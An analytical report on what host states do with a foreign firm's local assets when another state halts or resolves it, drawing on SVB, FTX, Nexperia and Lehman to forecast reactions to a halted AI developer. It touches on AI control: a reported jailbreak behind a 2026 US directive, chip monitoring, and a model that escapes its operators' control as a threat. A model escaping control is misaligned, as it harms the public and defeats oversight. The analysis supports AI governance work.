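Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, but American regulators had not treated it as a bank whose failure could endanger others. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on the sale of bonds. By the end of the next day customers had withdrawn over $40 billion and were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion. On Friday 10 March the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, took control of the bank. Foreign authorities had a weekend to respond, about as long as they had with Lehman.

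The British business had been a branch until August 2022, when the bank converted it into a subsidiary under British rules for foreign branches that grow large. On the Friday evening the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into an insolvency procedure. Customers would have received insured deposits quickly and waited for the rest, which would have hurt technology companies that kept their payroll money there. Early on Monday the Bank of England instead used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. All its depositors kept access to their money, and the British government paid nothing.

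The German business was a branch with total assets of €789.2 million at the end of 2022. That Monday BaFin (2023) barred it from making payments or disposing of assets and closed it to customers. BaFin said it needed to secure the assets until the American authorities decided what would happen to the parent. The branch made loans but took no deposits, so BaFin was not protecting local savers or the German deposit insurance scheme.

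The German branch was part of the bank in California, which owned its loans, so BaFin had no separate company to sell. The FDIC was moving the bank's business to a new bridge bank, which had to apply for a licence to operate in Germany. BaFin granted the licence on 20 March, and a new branch took over all the old branch's business (BaFin 2023). The payment stop did not apply to the new branch, which could open normally.

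| | British subsidiary | German branch |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the assets | A British company | The American bank |
| Who could sell the business | The Bank of England | The FDIC |
| What the host did on Monday | Sold it to HSBC | Stopped payments |
| What customers waited for | The weekend sale | A German licence for the bridge bank |

A subsidiary gave the British authorities more control, but they also needed a healthy business and a willing buyer. The German result depended on the American authorities, who set up a solvent bridge bank within days. That let BaFin release the assets without making anyone in Germany worse off. BaFin's freeze held the assets in place until the home authority acted, whereas its 2008 payment stop on Lehman's Frankfurt bank led to insolvency.

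A foreign branch's customers can do much worse if the home country leaves them out of its rescue. The American authorities protected all of the bank's deposits in the United States, including those above the insurance limit, but not deposits at its branch in the Cayman Islands. The Cayman depositors became ordinary creditors of the failed bank.

### FTX Japan: the 2008 order used again

FTX held cash and cryptocurrency for customers around the world. In early November 2022 it ran short of both and stopped withdrawals. Its Japanese subsidiary also stopped withdrawals, without clearly explaining why, but kept accepting new deposits. On the evening of 10 November the subsidiary's supervisor, a regional bureau of Japan's finance ministry, ordered it to suspend business and keep assets in Japan. The parent filed for bankruptcy in the United States the next day.

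The Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions against FTX Japan, Inc* (2022) lists legal powers that include the three articles of the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act the agency had used against Lehman Brothers Japan. One of the three, Article 56-3, was used for the asset order.

The reasons were almost the same too. In 2008 the agency wanted to prevent an "outflow of money from Lehman's assets to overseas affiliated companies". In 2022 the finance minister, Shunichi Suzuki, said that customers must not suffer from an outflow of their assets to affiliates, "both domestic and foreign" (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi, Minister of Finance*, 2022). He put customers first, whereas the 2008 order referred to creditors and investors, but the 2022 order also mentioned "the interests of creditors and investors" (translated in The Block, *FTX Japan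 ordered by country's financial regulator to suspend operations*, 2022).

The asset formula again left out debts to creditors abroad, according to Monolith Law Office's *The Importance of “User Protection” for Crypto Assets Exchange Service Providers*. The 2022 order differed in having an end date, 9 December. The regulators issued a new order that day, which the agency announced in a second notice titled *Administrative Actions against FTX Japan, Inc* (2022). They issued another in March 2023 that ran until June.

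Withdrawals resumed at noon on 21 February 2023, 101 days after the American filing, according to FTX Japan (2024). Customers could withdraw their full balances in the currency or cryptocurrency they had held, once they had verified their accounts and moved their balances to another platform, Liquid Japan. Some were slow to do so, or never did, and Custodiem (2026), which now runs the accounts, was still offering withdrawals in March 2026.

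Most other FTX customers received their first payments on 18 February 2025, two years later. Japanese customers could withdraw their bitcoin itself, but the American bankruptcy plan converted other customers' claims to dollars at November 2022 prices. Under the plan, a customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $17,000. If the claim was small enough for the first round of payments, the customer received about $20,000 with interest, when one bitcoin cost more than $90,000.

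The asset order was only partly responsible for this. Japanese law also required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. FTX Japan's *Notice on Administrative Action* (2023) says that it held customers' cash in a trust account and their cryptocurrency in "cold wallets", which keep the codes that control it offline. The company also said that its assets exceeded its debts. If the money had already gone to the parent, as much of LBIE's had, an order to keep it in Japan would have come too late. The regulator still had good reason to act, because the people in charge can move even separate assets out of the country.

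FTX Japan was also part of the American bankruptcy, so its new managers abroad could have resisted the repayments. But by December 2022, FTX Japan had reported that headquarters approved the plan to reopen withdrawals. The order kept the assets in place, and the American side's consent let customers collect them without a long dispute over which proceeding took priority.

Japan had also been lucky. The regulator could issue the order only because FTX Japan dealt in derivatives and had registered under the securities law, as Jiji Press' *暗号資産の国内保有命令新設 海外流出対策で法改正へ* (2024) reported. Exchanges that only bought and sold cryptocurrency came under a different law, which contained no such power. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Bill Partially Amending the Payment Services Act* describes the government's plan to extend the power to those exchanges. Parliament passed the bill in 2025, and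 the law firm Miyake & Partners gives 1 June 2026 as the date it took effect, three and a half years after FTX failed.

### The Bahamas against Delaware

FTX had its headquarters in the Bahamas, where its company was called FTX Digital Markets. On 10 November 2022 the Bahamian securities regulator froze that company's assets, and a court appointed a provisional liquidator. Around a hundred other FTX companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware the next day under a new chief executive, John Ray. The liquidator and Ray's team therefore each claimed authority over parts of the same business.

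The Bahamian liquidators and Ray's team disagreed about which company the international customers had dealt with, and billions of dollars depended on the answer. In May 2022, FTX had rewritten its terms of service to name FTX Digital Markets, its Bahamian company, as the provider. The liquidators argued that the customers, and the assets held for them, had therefore moved to that company. Ray's team answered that the move had never really happened and that the Bahamian company was a minor part of the group. Lehman's clients had faced a similar problem.

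The regulator made the dispute worse on 12 November, when it had cryptocurrency transferred to digital wallets under its own control. It said it was protecting the assets from theft, and hackers had taken hundreds of millions of dollars from FTX the night before. Ray's team said the transfers were unauthorised and violated the American bankruptcy proceedings. The regulator valued the assets at more than $3.5 billion, but Ray's team put them at less than a tenth of that, because most were tokens that FTX had created and that few people would now buy.

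The liquidators also wanted access to FTX's databases. Ray's team at first refused because it did not trust the Bahamian government with them. In January 2023 the two sides agreed to share information, but by March they were in court again over who owned the assets.

The two sides settled in December 2023, and courts in both countries approved the agreement. International customers could claim in either the Bahamas or the United States and would receive substantially the same amount at about the same time. Neither side had to concede whose customers they were. This was a more complete solution than Lehman's estates had found, but it still took 13 months, and customers then waited another 14 months for their first payments.

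### Why the outcomes differed

Host authorities released assets, or never froze them, when someone credible had taken responsibility for the debts. Switzerland and UBS took responsibility for Credit Suisse, and the FDIC did so for the German branch of Silicon Valley Bank. FTX had no such backer in November 2022, and Japan and the Bahamas acted before its parent filed for bankruptcy. The same pattern fits Dexia and Lehman in 2008.

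Preparation helped in both Switzerland and Japan, and it did not depend on foreign governments keeping a promise during a crisis. FINMA's months of work gave Switzerland a choice, and because Japan required customers' assets to be kept separate, its regulator had assets it could protect. An AI developer would probably have more in common with FTX than with Credit Suisse, since it is not a bank and some of its most valuable property is data that people can copy or move within hours.

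Three cases cannot establish a rule, especially when they differ in so many ways. Credit Suisse had a CMG, but it also had a rich home state, a willing buyer and a run that came in two waves five months apart. Any of these could explain why its foreign businesses stayed open. The cases were also not independent, because the failure of Silicon Valley Bank helped start the final run on Credit Suisse and made the Swiss authorities more afraid of imposing losses on bondholders. No bank with a CMG has failed without public money or a buyer, so host authorities have not had to decide whether to leave assets within reach of a foreign parent that may be unable to repay them.

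## What a state could freeze at an AI developer

Regulators in 2008 mostly froze cash and securities. An AI developer has cash too, but a halt order would mainly target the chips it uses, its model weights, and the software and passwords that make them usable. Other companies own much of the equipment, and identical copies of the weights may be stored in several countries.

### What a developer holds

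The table describes a typical large developer with offices and customers in several countries.

| Holding | Where it is and who holds it | Can a local order hold it? | Does it work without the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the developer owns | In a data centre, often on the books of a subsidiary | Yes, because they are bulky and easy to find | Only with power, cooling, spare parts, skilled staff and a model to run |
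| Leased compute | In the data centre of a cloud company, which owns or leases the chips | Yes, through an order to the cloud company | Yes, for other customers |
| Weights | Wherever the developer trains or runs the model; the parent usually owns the rights | The local copy, if nobody deletes it first | Yes, with enough compute, the decryption keys and the right software |
| Customers' data and customised models | On cloud servers; customers usually own their data | Yes, if the servers are local | The data does, but a customised model usually needs the original one |
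| Prepaid credits | In the accounts of the company that signed the contract | Only as a claim on that company | No, because customers can spend them only on a running service |
| Cash | In bank accounts, probably mostly the parent's | Yes, if the account is local | Yes |
| Staff | In local offices, usually employed by a subsidiary | Not for long, since they can resign | Partly, if they can still log in |
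| Credentials and software | On central systems, usually under head office's control | Rarely, because head office can cancel a password from abroad | Often not |

Customers could face much the same trouble as LBIE's clients. A business that had prepaid $1 million to use a model and used $400,000 of it would usually be an ordinary creditor for the remaining $600,000. It would still own the documents it had uploaded, but might be unable to retrieve them if an authority had shut down the service that stored them.

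Customised models are harder to separate from the developer. A developer may store a customer's version as a small file of adjustments to a standard model. Even if the customer owned that file, they could not use it without the standard model's weights. An order against one popular model could therefore disable every version that customers had built on it.

The last row of the table may matter most, because Lehman's companies struggled after losing the systems they shared, and an AI developer depends on shared systems even more. Officials could take over a building full of working chips and find that nobody inside had the passwords to use them.

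### Anthropic's arrangements in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more about its compute than most developers because it plans to sell shares to the public. It is a Delaware company based in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October.

Anthropic gets most of its compute from other companies. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda, together worth roughly $637 billion. Other estimates of what Anthropic has promised to spend go up to about $800 billion, probably because they count different contracts. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

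Even a single rack of chips can involve several companies. Anthropic has five-year leases on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment site's account pieced together from earlier reports, describes one such deal, in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The sites were reportedly in New York, Texas and Louisiana, among other places. A state that seized those chips would take them from the separate company and its lenders, and Anthropic would lose only the use of them.

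Some suppliers can also end their contracts. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. A cloud company that received an order about Anthropic's models could therefore gain customers for its competing products even if it lost money as a supplier.

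Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27 per cent went on serving paying customers and at least 66 per cent on training, research and internal use. A state that wanted to stop training but let hospitals and businesses keep using existing models would need Anthropic or its suppliers to separate the two kinds of work, because it could not stop training alone by closing one set of buildings.

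Suppliers could probably help with this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor or control AI chips. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. In tests with customers who were not trying to hide anything, software recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy.

The reported TPU sites are all in the United States, so a foreign government might find little equipment that Anthropic owned. A developer's foreign subsidiary may have only an office, some staff, a bank account and contracts with local customers. The valuable equipment there would more often belong to a cloud company, in a data centre that runs Claude alongside many other customers' software.

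### A halted developer may be solvent

Lehman's insolvency gave courts and regulators a reason to act and a legal procedure to follow. But an AI developer could receive a halt order while it still had plenty of money. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand in October 2026. It made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

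If the developer is solvent, no administrator takes over, no court stops creditors from suing, and no insolvency law ranks the claims on its assets. Its directors stay in charge and can move assets, go to court or negotiate. A state that wants to hold the local assets needs some other legal power. But a solvent developer can refund its customers and pay its staff, which removes one of the main reasons host authorities had for freezing Lehman's assets.

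Insolvency law would probably be irrelevant to a halt of a few weeks, but it could become important if the halt lasted a year or two. If Anthropic's income stopped, $131 billion would cover about seven years of compute at the early 2026 rate. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. At that rate the money would last about 15 months. Both calculations leave out salaries and any new money from investors, and Anthropic could renegotiate some contracts.

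### Why chips and weights are unlike cash

In the earlier examples, home and host authorities were dividing a fixed amount, so Lehman's other companies could not use the money that Japan's regulator kept in Tokyo. If a host authority kept a copy of a model's weights, however, the developer could go on using its own copy.

Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. At one gigabyte a second, someone could copy it in about 17 minutes. The developer would lose exclusive control of the model, which might be worth many billions of dollars, but would still find its own copy of the weights intact when it checked.

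A halt is harder for a state to enforce when there are several copies of a model. A regulator that secures 90 per cent of a bank's cash has protected most of what creditors can recover, but a state that secures nine of ten copies of a model has stopped very little if the tenth is on a working cluster of chips. Encryption helps if the keys are kept apart from the copies, because a stolen or frozen copy is useless without them.

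Chips are a better target for a halt order than model weights because nobody can copy them. Ansari notes that large computing sites are detectable because they use a lot of power, and that governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and serving millions of users takes many chips. A state that controls the chips therefore limits how widely anyone can use the weights, although a small cluster might still be enough for some dangerous purposes.

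Tools for controlling chips remotely are mostly unfinished. Researchers have proposed chips that count their own calculations and stop at a limit, but Ansari found no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of them were in use. For now, a government has to rely on the operator's staff, cut off the power, or send people to the building.

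An order that freezes only the developer's property does not cover leased chips. The cloud company could rent the same chips to another developer the next day. That would satisfy a state that only wanted to stop one model, but a state that wanted to keep the compute for its own use would have to give orders to the cloud company, which may have its head office in a third country.

### Who operates the data centres outside the United States

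Two governments can easily claim jurisdiction over the same data centre. The country where it stands can rely on the territorial principle, which lets a state regulate what happens within its borders. If the operator has its head office in another country, that country can rely on the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often these two countries differ. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, then checked the underlying sources by hand. By late 2024 they had found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. The count includes both planned and working projects, which could be data centres, supercomputers or cloud services. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site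 or provided cloud services there.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company working in its own country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not known | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half of the total by value. Richardson and colleagues say foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the investment, but this seems to include Chinese companies in China. Without them the figure is about 49 per cent.

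They then estimated how much of the world's compute the United States could claim some authority over. Another research group had put 54 per cent of capacity on American soil. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, the total comes to 76 per cent:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The estimate counts projects with unknown operators as not run by American companies. American companies account for about 75 per cent of the investment in projects with known operators, and applying that share to the unknown ones would raise the total to almost 90 per cent. However, the sample probably misses many Chinese sites, and including them would lower the total. The standard question also referred to "sovereign compute projects", so the search may have favoured projects that governments like to publicise. The 76 per cent figure is best taken as a sign that American reach is very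 wide.

Richardson and colleagues distinguish claiming jurisdiction from having control. Whether a government can make anyone hand over data or switch off a model depends on its power to enforce the order, the company's cooperation and any agreements with other countries. Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Norway. The US government could order the company to shut down a model there, and its engineers might be able to do so from Seattle. Norwegian police could take control of the building and its chips, but they would need somebody with the company's credentials to start the model again, so the US government would have the better chance of controlling what ran there.

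Conversely, an order from Washington might achieve little if local staff had the credentials and a copy of the weights. The United States would still have some influence, because the site would eventually need replacement chips, and every AI project for which the review found chip information used American designs.

### The American order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the United States effectively shut down two of Anthropic's models worldwide. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, and offered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations. At 5.21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including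 Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's citizenship in real time. The letter did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Both models were off by midnight, the R Street Institute reports. The suspension also covered partner services such as Amazon's Bedrock, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept running.

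The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was justified. The government was worried about a jailbreak (a way to get round a model's safeguards) that Amazon's researchers had reportedly found. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. S&P Global reports that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

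The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. According to Just Security, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether letting somebody use a model counts as an export. Anthropic complied anyway, so the order had its effect without a court testing this argument.

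The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered chips. This is a good objection to controls on weights that people have already downloaded, but a weaker one to controls on a service that one company runs through central accounts, because the company can close those accounts within hours.

The government then eased the restrictions in stages. Reddie (2026) describes a late-June letter that restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 began to return the next day.

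This was close to a halt order, although it stopped people from using the models without stopping Anthropic from training new ones. The home authority succeeded without seizing chips or asking another government for help. Host governments had little opportunity to keep the models running, because the company obeyed and controlled access centrally. The case is much weaker evidence about a developer that resists, or one whose foreign offices can run the weights themselves.

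### Other powers and voluntary pauses

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers access to the European market, so a developer could obey and continue to train and sell the model elsewhere. It also does not allow the Commission to take over chips or weights.

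Governments can put pressure on a developer without a formal order. NDTV Profit reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it limited the first release to "a small group of trusted partners" at the American government's request. But OpenAI said this kind of oversight should not become the long-term default.

Developers can also challenge a government in court. In March the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in one paused the designation, but the appeals court in the other refused to, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

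Apart from these government actions, the pauses that developers reported up to October 2026 were voluntary. A company that pauses by choice decides what to stop and when to restart, and it keeps control of its systems everywhere. Such pauses show that stopping is technically possible, but they don't show what a host government would do with a developer's local operations after another state had halted the developer.

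### Nexperia: a company divided by two governments

Nexperia shows how a solvent technology company can split when states give it conflicting orders. The company, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars, industrial equipment and household appliances. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018. Nexperia's European factories made silicon wafers, and its plants in China and Southeast Asia cut them up and packaged them as finished chips. One plant in Dongguan, China, handled about 70 per cent of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

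In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War-era law to take effective control of Nexperia. The government wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026). The Standard's *Nexperia's China unit nears fully local production of chips* dates the intervention to September, while other reports give October, probably because the government did not announce it immediately. A Dutch court also removed Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive.

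China responded in October by restricting exports of the chips that Nexperia finished there. Stopping the chips at the border was enough, so China did not need to seize the plants. Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia China claims to be making chips using 12-inch wafers* reports that Honda had to suspend production at factories in China and Japan. Nexperia's Chinese unit declared itself independent, and the Dutch head office stopped sending it wafers, saying the unit had not paid for them.

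The governments had split Nexperia within weeks, and each side now had half of a production line. Both governments partly relaxed their measures in November, and China let exports for civilian use resume as part of a trade deal with the United States. But the managers did not reunite the company, and the wafer shipments did not restart.

The dispute spread to computer systems. In March 2026 the Chinese unit accused head office of disabling its employees' office accounts, and China's commerce ministry warned of new disruption to chip supplies. Head office said it had acted to protect its own systems because the unit's managers had set up unauthorised email systems and moved company devices to other networks. It said it had not touched the factories' systems. Whichever account was right, the two halves could no longer safely share a network.

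Nexperia's Chinese unit kept producing after it lost its wafer supply. In spring 2026 a company source told AFP that the Dongguan plant was running at 60 to 70 per cent of its original capacity by drawing on stockpiles, customers' wafers and other Chinese suppliers. By August, after 330 days of disruption, the unit said it had complete Chinese supply chains for two important types of chip, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). Both claims come from the company, which has customers to reassure, but they suggest that cutting off a well-equipped local unit can push it to become independent.

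An AI developer's local unit could recover much faster than this or not at all. If it had the chips, weights and credentials, it could run the model immediately, with no equivalent of the missing wafers to wait for. If it had only the chips, no other supplier could sell it the same model. It could still run a different model, perhaps one with published weights, so the site would remain useful to the host country.

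Nexperia was still divided in November 2026. Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said it could still reunite with the Chinese operations or take a stake in them, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). He thought Wingtech should receive compensation if the split became permanent. The Dutch business had gained orders from customers who wanted chips that did not depend on China, so it had less reason to reunite quickly.

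## What other states would probably do after one halts a developer

Host governments would probably act within days to hold on to whatever a halted developer had in their countries. Whether they would then stop its models or keep them running is much harder to predict. No state has yet halted a developer whose foreign sites could carry on without it, so forecasts have to draw on Lehman, the failures of 2022 and 2023, and the American order against Anthropic in June 2026.

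### A developer in three countries

Suppose a solvent AI developer has its head office and 60 per cent of its compute in State A, 25 per cent in State B and 15 per cent in State C. Hospitals and tax offices in C use its models every day. One Friday evening, A's government decides the newest model is dangerous and orders the developer to stop training and running all its models everywhere, and the developer obeys.

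How much compute stops depends largely on whether B's site holds a copy of the weights and whether people in B can run the site without head office's staff and credentials.

On the first day, head office closes the central accounts that customers and foreign sites use. Anthropic did this in under seven hours in June 2026. B's officials hear the news on Saturday and order the local managers to leave the chips, data and records where they are. If the site has the weights and its own credentials, B can also tell local staff to keep the models running. If it lacks either, the site stops operating.

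During the first week, officials in B work out who owns the chips and who can log in. If they can use the chips but have no model weights, they can load a model with published weights within days. C asks A for an exemption. Suppose C's essential services need a third of the site there, which is 5 per cent of the developer's compute, and A exempts them after a few weeks. The American government did something similar when it restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations within three weeks of its order.

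Within a year, B could replace the site's login systems and hire its own engineers. It still could not run the developer's models unless it had the weights and, if they were encrypted, the key.

The table is based on the assumptions that B uses every chip it can unless it joins the halt, that A keeps its own chips idle, and that C restarts only the exempted part of its site.

| What B starts with | Idle after a day | Idle after a week | Idle after a year | Running the halted models after a year |
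|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights and no independent access | 100% | 100% | 70% | 5% |
| Independent access but no weights | 100% | 75% | 70% | 5% |
| Weights but no independent access | 100% | 100% | 70% | 5%, or 30% if B gets the decryption keys |
| Weights and independent access | 75% | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| Any of these, but B joins the halt | 100% | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Suppose state A halts a developer that also has chips in state B. Unless B joins the halt, the chips there will be running again within a year. How soon they restart depends on access, but they can run the halted models only if B has usable weights. A would therefore gain more from keeping the decryption keys out of B than from knowing exactly how many chips B has.

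Even if B had everything it needed, the halt would slow research. A training run that took three months on all the developer's compute would take about a year on B's quarter of it, assuming B could find the researchers. The halt would disrupt access to existing models less, because B could serve its own users first and turn away the rest.

Whether the developer obeys matters at least as much as what B chooses. If head office refused the order, A could send police into the sites in its own territory and stop 60 per cent of the compute on the first day. The other 40 per cent would keep running until A forced the managers to comply or B and C closed their sites.

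### Five predictions

The percentages below are judgements, because too few similar cases exist to calculate them. They are for a halt that lasts at least a month, covers all the developer's main models and affects large sites in at least two other countries.

| Prediction | Chance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one host issues a binding order within three days, often within hours of the news, under a law it already has | 75% | No host does so, although several have the power |
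| The first host order mainly forbids removing or deleting hardware, data and records | 65% | The first order closes the site for good, or tells the operator to keep serving customers |
| Some customers lose access to their data or prepaid services for more than a month | 80% | Nearly all can collect their data and get refunds within a month |
| A host without the shared systems and credentials cannot use a site it has seized for at least a week | 85% | Such a host has the site working within days |
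| Hosts respond differently, according to what each would lose | 70% | Hosts with very different stakes act alike, or those with similar stakes split along the lines of their alliances |

### How fast hosts would act

Japan and Germany issued orders within hours of LBHI's bankruptcy filing. Their regulators had a weekend's warning and clear powers over a licensed financial firm. Most governments lack similar powers over an AI developer and would probably have to use emergency, national security or foreign investment laws, as the Dutch government did with Nexperia.

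The main evidence that other states would not respond quickly comes from June 2026, after Anthropic switched off its two models. The European Commission said it was assessing the practical impact and that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. European politicians protested and called for more investment, but no government is known to have seized anything.

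Other states had little to seize, since Anthropic controlled access centrally and its other models kept working. A government would be in a position much closer to Japan's in 2008 if it had an idle data centre on its soil and some reason to fear that the developer would empty it. So the prediction depends on the host state having a large site as well as a law it can use.

### What the first orders would forbid

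Officials who do not yet know how dangerous a model is can still tell people not to remove anything. Such an order has little downside for them and leaves their other choices open. Japan's first order against Lehman let the company keep trading, and Japan suspended it only later that day. But the Lehman evidence is mixed, because South Korea suspended LBIE's branch straight away.

An order to an AI developer would also have to forbid deletion, since head office can delete a copy of the weights remotely. If A had told a cloud company to delete the same files, the company could not obey both orders. BNY faced a similar conflict when courts in London and New York disagreed about Lehman's collateral, and it kept the collateral until the parties settled. A cloud company would probably also try to wait, keeping the files but switching the model off.

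A host state that already believes the model is dangerous would shut the site immediately, and one that cannot do without the model would order the operator to keep the site open. Both are less likely than other hosts to start with a simple ban on removal.

### What customers would lose

Ten months after LBIE failed, its hedge fund clients had recovered almost none of their assets. An AI developer's customers should recover more, because a solvent company can pay refunds and anyone with access can copy data without taking it from someone else. But they could wait weeks for their files if a host froze the servers or head office closed the accounts needed to retrieve them.

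In June, new sessions moved to another Claude model, although running Fable 5 sessions ended in errors and requests from customers' own software failed, according to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). A halt that covered every model would remove that fallback. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model that the order shut down (Antena 3, *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*). Hospitals can usually pause a pilot, but a hospital that had already replaced its older software might have no system to return to.

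### Whether a seized site would work

LBIE's administrators had staff and computers, but many of the systems they needed ran in New York. An AI site is likely to depend on head office even more. It may also need the cloud company's credentials to start the machines and the developer's to load and run the model. A host state that persuaded only the cloud company to help would be able to use the machines but not run the developer's model.

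This is the safest of the five predictions because it does not depend on anyone's motives. It would be wrong if developers gave their foreign sites full independence, which some governments may now demand. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded to the June order by saying that a country relying on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight, Antena 3 reported.

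### Which hosts would cooperate

Dexia's public owners in Belgium and France kept the bank together because they would have lost money if it broke up. By the same reasoning, C would probably cooperate with A, because C needs a working service, cannot run its own site, and has more to gain from an exemption than from a seizure. B is more likely to act independently, especially if it already has the weights and credentials.

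The same loss can also lead governments to different long-term plans. After the June order, some of the European researchers quoted by The Decoder wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. A country that followed his advice would have more influence over A, but also more to lose if it broke with A. The prediction is about a host's position when the halt begins, and that position may change quickly if the halt continues.

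### A dangerous model threatens the host too

Lehman is a poor guide to how another state hosting the developer's operations would respond if it feared the model itself. In 2008, a freeze protected local creditors at the expense of people abroad. But a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, or escapes its operators' control, could do as much harm in the host state as in the state that ordered the halt. The host might then join the halt out of the same self-interest that led regulators to ring-fence Lehman's assets.

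The choice depends on what B expects to gain and lose. Let G be the benefit to B of running the model, L the cost to B of a disaster, and p the chance that stopping B's copy would prevent that disaster. B has reason to stop if

pL > G

Suppose B's gain from running the model, G, is 20 and its loss if the model causes harm, L, is 100. If B's experts put the probability of harm, p, at 10 per cent, the expected loss is 10 and B keeps the model running. If A shows them evidence that raises p to 25 per cent, the expected loss is 25 and B stops. A can therefore change B's decision by sharing good information, without any threat or payment.

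B's choice can still be bad for everyone else. If the disaster would also cost other countries 200, the total expected loss at a 10 per cent risk is 30, which is more than B's gain of 20. B ignores most of that loss because it falls on other countries, much as a host authority in 2008 ignored the damage its freeze did abroad. B also has less reason to stop if other states are running the same model. If half the risk would remain anyway, stopping would save B 12.5 even on A's evidence, less than its gain of 20.

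The halting state's evidence would be important to other states, but they might not get it. Anthropic said the American letter in June gave no specifics about the national security concern. The letter was also intended to keep the models from foreigners, so a foreign government could reasonably suspect that the next warning about danger was meant to protect an American lead. A state that wanted others to join a halt would have to stop its own citizens from using the model too, and let foreign experts test its claims.

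### Rivalry may keep the chips running

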